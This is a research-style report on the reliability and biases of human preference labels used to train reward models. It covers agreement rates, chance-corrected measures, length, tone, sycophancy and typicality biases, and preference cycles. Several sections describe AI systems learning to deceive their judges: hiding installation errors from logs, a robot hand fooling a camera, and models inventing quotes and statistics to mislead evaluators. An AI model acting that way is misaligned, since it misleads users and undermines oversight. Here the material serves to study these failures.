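*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few figures on repeat agreement for chatbot answers. It tested whether people like answers that draw on a chatbot's memories of them. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one generated with access to those memories and one without. They gave their preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

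Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 34 of 46 (73.9%) when they had originally called the answer "much better" and 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The formula gives reward differences of about 1.7 and 0.9 for these rates, so "much better" would mean roughly twice the difference of "slightly better".

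With 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily lie between 57% and 79%, and chance could explain the gap between the two groups. An answer of "about the same" in the second session also counted as a failure to repeat, so some of the 24 failures may not have been reversals.

Two answers can be very different and still be about equally good, which may explain why people were not more consistent even though the pairs were chosen to differ. A language model had screened 100 candidate pairs for each participant and kept the 15 with the largest differences due to memory. When the model writing the answers had ordinary instructions about using memories, people preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%.

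Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) report a much higher figure in *PARIKSHA*. They had workers in India compare answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages, and allowed ties. For 10% of the pairs, they added a duplicate with the order of the answers reversed. On average, the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. Reversing the order makes the test stricter, because a person who always picks the left-hand answer would appear consistent if the order stayed the same.

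At least three differences between the studies could explain the gap.

- **Voting.** The verdict on each pair in *PARIKSHA* was normally the majority of three people. If each person picks the more popular answer with probability 0.80, the majority does so with probability 0.90, and two such majorities match 81% of the time. Voting could therefore account for more than half of the gap between 68% and 90%.
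- **Material.** The models in *PARIKSHA* ranged from GPT-4o to small models that sometimes produced gibberish in these languages, so many comparisons must have been easy. In the memory study, a single strong model wrote both answers in each pair.
- **Delay.** Three days is long enough to forget an answer or to change one's mind. Watts and colleagues do not specify, in describing their test, how much time passed or whether the same people judged both versions. Someone who sees a pair again after an hour may simply remember what they chose.

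Neither study varied the delay while keeping the material the same, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. The 68% figure is more relevant to a developer who collects one label per pair on similar answers from a good model.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who guess will agree half the time if they have two options and a quarter of the time if they have four. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*, which rescales the agreement rate $a$ by the rate $e$ expected from chance:

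$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. $e$ depends on how often each person uses each label. When people choose between two completions in random positions, $e$ is about 0.5, so 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0.36. *Fleiss' kappa* is a related measure for more than two people. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows for missing answers, and on a graded scale it can count a small disagreement as less serious than a reversal.

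Measures of agreement can mislead when one label dominates. For *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was still 0, because two people accepting at those rates would agree 99.5% of the time by chance. There was only one rejection, so the data can't show whether the two people would recognise the same faults. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to such measures, advises researchers to choose one that suits the task's design and to report how they handled imbalance, missing answers and uncertainty.

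People who rate consistently can still disagree with each other. Qiu and colleagues had people rate the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale and repeated some pairs with the order reversed. People gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases and were never more than one point off, yet alpha between people was only 0.33 to 0.61. The study collected similarity ratings rather than preferences.

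Researchers could calculate how much people differ if they measured both repeat agreement and agreement between people on the same preference pairs. For a given pair, repeat agreement exceeds agreement between people by twice the variance of $p$ across people. For example, if half of the judges prefer A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5, repeat agreement is 66% and agreement between people is 58%. The memory study doesn't allow this comparison because each participant judged answers to their own questions.

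### How often two people agree

The early projects reported quite different rates of agreement. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers choose the best of four completions, so guessing would have produced 25% agreement. The labellers agreed with each other on 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the Reddit summaries, while the researchers agreed among themselves on 62% and 61%. The team attributed much of the disagreement to how similar completions sampled from one policy are. On the summaries, labellers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers (46% against 38%). Random errors alone would not produce this gap, which hints that the labellers shared a standard that the researchers did not.

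Stiennon and colleagues responded by training labellers more closely and giving them regular feedback. Two labellers then agreed on 72% of the comparisons in the training data. This was about as consistent as the researchers who had written the instructions, who agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points) on a subset of comparisons between summaries from one fine-tuned model. Their agreement rose to about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons, though discussion may have corrected misreadings or just persuaded some researchers to give way.

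The same project allows a rough test of the formula. If everyone has $p = 0.83$, as 72% agreement implies, the majority of three labellers should agree with a researcher 78% of the time. In practice, using the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting would have made no difference if every pair had been either obvious or so close that people chose at random. Most pairs therefore seem to fall in between, where people can detect which completion is better but often get it wrong.

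The labellers who produced training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who were hired to see whether the model suited other people and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Careful selection evidently does not guarantee higher agreement. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, selected their crowd workers mainly for how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations were, and described the workers' agreement with Anthropic's researchers, about 63%, as poor.

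Agreement is not clearly higher in more recent datasets. For *TaP* (2025), a method of generating preference data, agreement between people was close to 80% on 300 samples. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed only 56.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. Carelessness may not be the cause, since persuasiveness depends heavily on the reader and all the participants had passed two attention checks.

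In *SocialArena* (2026), three people each chose from four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of samples, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing. The study calls this a high level of consistency, but two of the three people picked at random would have agreed only about 57% of the time. The 6.25% figure also assumes that guessers would use all four labels equally often, which makes the comparison too favourable.

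In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers from six models. The researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the others, and the remaining five had an alpha of 0.47, a figure that the exclusion necessarily raised. In 63% of their disagreements, one person declared a tie and the other chose a side. When both chose a side, the average kappa was 0.68, equivalent to about 84% agreement. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a similar pattern from Zheng et al. (2023), where people agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. Much of the apparent disagreement in such data is therefore about whether a difference is big enough to matter rather than which answer is better.

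| Study | What people could choose | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | best of four | 46% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | better of two | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, training labellers | a ranking | 73% | 0.45 |
| Bai and colleagues, workers with researchers | better of two | 63% | 0.26 |
| Watts and colleagues | better of two, or a tie | – | 0.54 |
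| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | more persuasive of two | 56% | 0.12 |
| *SocialArena* | four labels | 57% | 0.42 |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | better of two, or a tie | – | 0.47 |

The last column gives each study's own kappa or alpha where the study reports one. The other values are calculated on the assumption that guessers would use all the options equally often and that rankings are compared pair by pair.

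The average preference of a large group can be stable even when its members often disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studied where people accept advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The split-half reliability was 0.966 to 0.975. If 60% of people prefer A to B, two people picked at random agree only 52% of the time, but with a thousand labels in each half, about 60% of the labels in both halves will favour A. A reward model trained on many similar comparisons benefits from this averaging, as long as the disagreements don't all lean the same way.

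### Why varied answers produce high agreement

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found almost perfect agreement among nine people who scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967, and the lowest for any two was 0.939. The answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a very small and old model, and covered facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. Such a model probably gets some of these questions right and fails completely on others.

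To see the effect, suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error. The correlation between two people is then

$$r = \frac{S^2}{S^2 + E^2}$$

where $S$ is the standard deviation of quality across the answers and $E$ is that of the errors. A correlation of 0.967 requires $S$ to be about 5.4 times $E$. If errors are typically 5 points, the quality of the answers must vary by about 27 points.

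If the same people score answers whose quality varies by only 5 points, their errors are no larger than before, but the correlation between two people's scores falls to 0.5. Two people would rank a random pair in the same order 92% of the time with the varied answers and 67% with the similar ones, if the scores follow bell curves. The 67% figure is typical of preference data for language models.

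The same effect appears in the comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a fine-tuned model and the other from a Reddit user, but only about 65% of the time when both were high-temperature samples from one policy after reinforcement learning. A developer who samples both completions from a single well-trained model should therefore expect lower agreement, even from equally careful judges.

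### Do the answers express preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many answers do not reflect a preference at all, whereas this report has so far treated each answer as a preference with some noise added. They think researchers should establish whether answers reflect preferences before working out how to combine them. Drawing on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions, they describe three ways an answer can fail to reflect a preference.

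The first is a *non-attitude*, an answer from someone with no opinion who replies to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers.

People may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They choose differently when told that a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told that it has a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. Similarly, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced to someone one day and evasive to the same person another day.

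Finally, people may understand the question differently. One judge may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Repeat tests can't detect this, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can still answer consistently. *Safe RLHF* (2023) offers some evidence of this. Crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference, but 69.00% when asked only about helpfulness and 66.53% when asked only about safety. Part of the disagreement on the overall question probably came from people weighing helpfulness and safety differently.

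Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are often real, especially when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that random utility, the idea behind the Bradley–Terry model, can describe a constructed preference. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. They object that the model doesn't distinguish this case from a non-attitude, or from a choice that depends on wording or position.

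A non-attitude may do little harm in a plain comparison. If people with no opinion choose at random, $p$ is 0.5 and the reward model learns that the two completions are equally good. That wastes labels, but it is a sensible conclusion about, for example, two polite replies to "Hello". The problem is more serious if people would form a firm view after some thought, or if people with no opinion choose based on an irrelevant feature.

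### The evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms

To test their argument, Ghafouri and colleagues first searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated similar material twice on a 100-point scale. They counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent and found 136 such cases among 683 pairs, or 20%. However, only 65 of the 136 pairs contained identical responses. In the others, the person may have preferred one response.

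When the model also had to be the same, 44 exact repeats remained. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement failures such as careless reading, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. They acknowledge that the 44 cases can't show how common such cases are, because they selected only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points. The classification also depended on their own judgement of whether anyone could have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes.

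These are also scores rather than comparisons, so a person may rate every answer 20 points lower in the afternoon and still put them in the same order.

In PluriHarms, the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart.

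The averages suggest these differences had more than one cause. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were almost the same, at 48 and 49. The individual differences cancelled out, as random noise would. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 80 and 65. Here the wording seems to have moved people in one direction, and asking more people would not remove that effect. But some raters may have thought the requests really differed.

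The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority view on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by 13.2 points. It defines inconsistency differently, as the variation in a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, divided by the variation in random groups of that person's ratings. Someone can therefore count as inconsistent for carefully distinguishing minor privacy questions from serious ones, and as consistent for rating them all 90.

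The less consistent half of annotators, by this measure, gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing them would raise the overall average by only about half that amount. The researchers also simulated majority votes by five people at a time. Compared with votes drawn from all annotators, the result reversed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Removing either half therefore changes some results. The analysis shows that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but it is weak evidence that the excluded people had no real preferences.

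Repeated comparisons would be a better test, and Ghafouri and colleagues propose a way to collect them that adds little labelling work. A developer would repeat 5–8% of each person's items, at least 20 items after they first appeared, and collect 15 to 20 repeats per person. This would catch someone who clicks at random on easy pairs. It is less suited to ranking people by reliability, because with 20 repeats the estimate of how often a person gives the same answer is only accurate to within about 20 percentage points.

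The developer would also need to choose carefully which pairs to repeat. The paper treats repeat agreement near 50% as a sign of non-attitudes, but a judge who followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly would give the same answer again on only 57% of random sky pairs.

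## Are the errors random, or do they favour certain answers?

A person who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice when shown the same pair again, so a repeat test won't reveal that their errors all favour longer answers. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for such errors. Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but not errors that depend on some feature of the text, which the reward model learns as if they were part of the reward.

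### How a bias becomes part of the reward

Suppose that length, or some other feature $f$ of a completion, sways people's choices:

$$\text{perceived reward} = \text{true reward} + w \times f$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the feature, and people's choices depend on the difference in perceived reward. In the sky example, suppose the clear answer A has 100 words, the muddled answer B has 300, and every 100 words add 1 to the perceived reward. A's perceived reward is then 2 + 1 = 3 and B's is 1 + 3 = 4. B wins 73% of comparisons, as often as A would win if length had no effect.

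If judges were merely careless, with half of all labels random clicks and no effect from length, A would still win 62% of the time, and with enough labels the developer would find the right order. With the length bias, a hundred labels put A's reward about 1 below B's, with a standard error of 0.23. Ten thousand labels reduce the standard error to 0.02 but leave the estimate just as wrong. Taking the majority vote of three judges makes the error worse, raising B's share of wins from 73% to 82%. Agreement rates don't reveal the bias either, because two judges agree on this pair 61% of the time with or without it.

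A reward model that fits these labels perfectly has learned the perceived reward, so during training the policy gets as much reward for adding 100 words of padding as for making a muddled explanation clear.

### Length

Winning answers are often longer, but that alone doesn't prove that judges overvalue length. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the winners of pairwise comparisons were systematically longer than the losers. Answers that did well in the comparisons also tended to score worse on the safety-critical parts of a rubric, so the extra length evidently didn't make them safer.

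Longer answers can also be better answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI graders scored answers against lists of criteria. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, and each grader's median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet two families of writers, averaging about 230 and 520 characters per answer, had almost the same average scores (0.875 and 0.868). Longer answers to the same question scored higher because they covered more of the criteria.

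To separate the effect of length from that of content, a researcher has to change one and keep the other the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to undo the change, so that both versions in a pair were the model's rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, as did four reward models.

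The reward models scored the padded version higher in 60.1% of cases. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning was +0.36 for a strong reward model but −0.12 for people, who on balance slightly disliked the exaggerated versions. A reward model can be more biased than its human judges. If longer answers in the training data are better on the whole, the model can learn to reward length itself, and it will then overrate padding that wouldn't fool a person. In a sample of the reward models' training data where only one of two answers used a list, the labels favoured the list 65.5% of the time. People mostly preferred lists in the controlled pairs too, so this seems to be a real human preference.

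### Confident tone

Tone is harder to defend as a sign of quality, because stating a false claim firmly doesn't make it true. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and hid the instruction from the judges. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each type of error.

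The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Assertiveness correlated with the quality ratings (0.68), but Hosking and colleagues point out that better answers may simply sound more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' checks is better evidence of a bias, though they concede that those checks are not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023.

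*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with AI judges. Four open models compared pairs of answers, and another model then rewrote the losing answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons. When they scored each answer separately, the order changed in only about 9% of cases. Some rewrites may have been real improvements, but that wouldn't explain why the two methods gave such different results.

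A second experiment by Tripathi and colleagues suggests a reason. They told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed its formatting instructions, and gave them pairs in which both answers did. When scoring the answers, the judges gave both the same score in 85–93% of cases, but when comparing them, they declared a tie in only 2–7%. A judge choosing between two answers that meet the criterion equally well can only go by irrelevant differences. If people behave the same way, tone and length have the most influence when both answers are of the same kind, as they often are when they come from a single policy. That would also count against the usual preference for comparisons over scores.

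### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these differences predicted people's choices on new pairs with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

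Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer won, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. In the notation above, a change from 50% to 56% means $w \times f$ is about 0.24, a quarter of the difference between A and B. A bias of this size would rarely make a bad answer win, but it could decide many close comparisons.

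Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, returned to the question with more data and a better definition. They argue that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so they had an AI grader judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader had matched the majority view of three researchers on 92% of test items. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

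| The user's claim | Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall effect weak. That is partly because the two answers were often equally agreeable. Among the other pairs, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. These percentages aren't adjusted for other differences between the answers, so an agreeable answer may have won for some other reason.

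They argue more convincingly that much of the effect comes from cases where agreeing with the user was right. In Anthropic's data, people favoured agreement much more when the user had the facts right than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers to their own questions, showed the opposite pattern. They may have wanted support in their own quarrels, while Anthropic's crowdworkers only imagined that they had written the request. So the weight $w$ depends on who is judging and what they are asked to do.

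Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar pattern for open flattery using controlled pairs. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of cases. But with only 100 pairs, the human figure is accurate to within about 10 percentage points, so it can't rule out an effect as small as the one Sharma and colleagues found.

### Familiar wording

People tend to like text that is easy to process and resembles what they have read before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and measure how typical a text is by the probability that a base model gives it:

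$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the base model generates one of two equally good answers ten times as often as the other. The more common answer then has a lead of 0.5 × log 10 = 1.15 and wins 76% of comparisons.

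To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer that human raters had marked as equally correct. They checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, with an $\alpha$ of 0.57 ± 0.07 for one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 for another.

The effect on training follows from the usual formula for the trained policy, which multiplies the base model's probabilities by $e^{\eta r}$. Inserting the biased reward gives

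$$\pi_{\text{trained}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot e^{\eta (r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}})} = \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta r_{\text{true}}}$$

The bias therefore works like a lower temperature among equally good answers. Suppose a base model produces three equally funny jokes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\eta = 2$, the exponent is 2, and the trained model produces them with probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

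This bias is unusual because it links the judges' errors to the sampling. The base model generates typical answers most often, so they make up most of the comparisons, and the judges also favour them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that such effects persist as preference data grows, and that even a perfectly estimated reward can contain them.

The size of the effect is less certain. Zhang, Yu and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to log-probabilities per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole completion, so a developer can't insert their estimates directly. Two equally correct answers may also differ in clarity, and clear text is probably more predictable. Not every model loses variety after fine-tuning, either. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some end up more varied than the text they should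 match, and some model families lose most of their variety when they learn from demonstrations, before any preference training.

### When the judge cannot see what happened

In the cases so far, the judge could in principle have noticed the problem by reading more carefully, but sometimes the necessary information isn't on the screen. The best-known example is the robot hand that moved between the camera and the object. More labels on the same images would only have rewarded this trick more reliably. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes fixing the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth.

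Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the general case. The person sees an observation $o$, forms a belief $b(s \mid o)$ about what really happened, $s$, and judges by the reward they expect under that belief:

$$r_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s b(s \mid o)\, r(s)$$

The main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose a failed installation with a visible error has a reward of −2. If the assistant hides the error, the true reward is −3, because the user finds out later. A person who sees a clean log thinks there is an 80% chance that nothing went wrong, which has a reward of 0, and a 20% chance of a hidden failure. They therefore expect a reward of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6. This is higher than −2, so they prefer the hidden failure 80% of the time, even though they suspect that errors might be hidden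 and reason sensibly from what they see.

With unlimited labels, the reward model learns $r_{\text{obs}}$, so training favours whatever looks best. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given course of events always looks the same to the judge, a policy that does best on appearance but not in reality must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it leads people to overestimate it more than they would the truly best policy. It shows overjustification if it gives up some true reward to stop people underestimating it, for example by filling the log with needless detail. The preference for long answers may partly have a similar origin, if people who can't check a short correct answer trust one that shows its reasoning.

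The proof assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, given their beliefs. Real judges also make other errors. If a developer knew what people believed when they saw each observation, the labels would sometimes be enough to recover the true reward, but in other cases no number of labels would be enough.

Limited time can hide information, just as a camera angle can. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to decide whether a model's answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens was right. Ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged output from before and after reinforcement learning. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

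| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The trained models invented quotations and statistics, gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

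However, the experiment has serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model for the question-answering task never saw the passage. The policy saw only the opening, which was too short to answer about 86–88% of the questions. A model can't learn to answer correctly without the necessary text, so it can only become more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passage, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study.

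They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The human results still show that people under time pressure accept many wrong answers if the argument is convincing enough, but they don't establish how often ordinary training produces such arguments. Extra time may not solve the problem. Casper and colleagues cite work by Saunders and others in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

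### Errors that judges share

A developer who asks several people about the same pair hopes that one person's mistake will be another's correct answer. This fails if they make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ judges give only as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, a thousand judges are worth about five.

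Judges' errors can favour certain answers when the judges share a misconception or a set of instructions. Casper and colleagues give the example of people who must pick text that satisfies certain constraints, and so come to prefer evasive answers that say little. Judges paid a fixed amount per example also have an incentive to take shortcuts, and many will find the same ones.

A newer possibility is that the judges all ask a chatbot. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media in September that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One admitted it and shared what they presented as their termination letter. Another said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts forbid the practice and that it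 immediately removes anyone it catches. These accounts show that some contractors use AI this way, but nobody has published how many labels are affected.

Such labels can do better on quality checks than honest ones. Suppose that each person independently picks the more popular of two completions 80% of the time, so that two people agree on 68% of pairs. If 30% of the workers instead copy one chatbot, which also picks the more popular completion in 80% of pairs and always gives the same answer for the same pair, average agreement rises to 71%. The copiers also have perfect repeat agreement, even though the developer now has fewer human judgements.

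Answers copied from the chatbot also bring its biases into the data many times over. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges of medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of at least 1.3 places in the ranking, even among answers to the same question. The AI judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues also favoured flattery far more than people did. A reward model trained on the copied answers would learn these biases as if they were human preferences.

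The cheating is hard to detect. According to Cox, reviewers look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and one internal document tells them not to use AI detectors because the detectors are unreliable. Most of those signs appear only in written text, such as a critique, so when a contractor just chooses between A and B, reviewers can check only the speed. A contractor who told Cox that they chose at random, or picked the worst answer on purpose, would be easier to find, because their labels would disagree with everyone else's.

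### Taste or error?

Not everything in the term $w \times f$ is a mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) concedes that people often want detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. The paper leaves open whether an unbiased preference would be uncorrelated with length. People can also have good reason to prefer familiar wording, which may be easier to read, and agreement with a user who is right. They have less reason to prefer a confident tone, at least where it hides a false statement.

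Preference labels alone can't show whether errors favour certain answers, because the labels depend only on the sum of true reward and bias. If people choose the longer answer, a developer can treat the effect of length as bias or as part of the true reward, and both predict the same choices. Separating bias from true reward requires evidence other than the comparisons.

Questions with known answers help separate errors from preferences. Wen and colleagues paid people more for correct verdicts, so those who accepted a false answer had failed at what they were trying to do. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to find factual errors, and a liking for firm statements doesn't justify missing one. To test the effect of persuasion, Sharma and colleagues had a language model write two answers to each of 266 common misconceptions, one correcting the user and one agreeing convincingly. They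 showed each pair to five crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up. The crowdworkers usually preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. They were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so a wish for flattery can't easily explain their choices.

For questions without a known answer, a developer could tell the judges what they had missed and ask again. If a judge who chose the longer answer switches after learning that its extra paragraph is padding, the first choice was an error. A judge who still prefers the longer answer probably likes the style.

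Researchers can also build differences in quality into the answers beforehand. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and collected 1,530 comparisons from practising lawyers. The lawyers preferred the version meant to be better in only 67% of comparisons. Yet the rankings computed from all the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. Since the errors largely disappeared when many judgements were combined, they must have been mostly random. The lawyers may still have shared a bias that favoured the better documents, such as a preference for length if those documents were also longer. Ruling that out would require some of the better versions to be shorter than the worse ones.

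## What is learned when no single reward explains the choices?

The Bradley–Terry model can fit the choices of a judge who overvalues length, although the rewards it learns are wrong. For some patterns of choice, no set of rewards fits. The learned reward is then a compromise, and it depends on which completions the developer sampled.

### Transitivity and cycles

Preferences are *transitive* if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and *complete* if the person has a preference between any two options. Zeng and colleagues explain that a reward function can represent preferences that are both transitive and complete.

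Since labels are noisy, statisticians state the condition in probabilities. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that people prefer completion $i$ to completion $j$. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, defines the weak form of the condition as

$$p_{ij} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ and } \ p_{jk} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \Rightarrow \quad p_{ik} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

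*Strong transitivity* also requires $p_{ik}$ to be at least as large as both $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$, so people prefer the best completion to the worst at least as often as they prefer the best to the middle one or the middle one to the worst. The Bradley–Terry model implies both conditions. In the sky example, people prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time, and A to C 88% of the time.

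In a *cycle*, most choices favour A over B, B over C and C over A, which violates even the weak form. A cycle can arise even when each person is consistent. Suppose three people rank three explanations of the sky: a short one, one built on an analogy and a thorough one.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | short | analogy | thorough |
| Ben | analogy | thorough | short |
| Carla | thorough | short | analogy |

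Ana and Carla prefer the short answer to the analogy, Ana and Ben prefer the analogy to the thorough answer, and Ben and Carla prefer the thorough answer to the short one. If a random one of the three gives each label, each answer beats one of the others with probability 2/3 and loses to the other with the same probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this a *Condorcet cycle*. The group then has no *Condorcet winner*, an answer that beats every other by majority. If three people ranked three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings would produce such a cycle.

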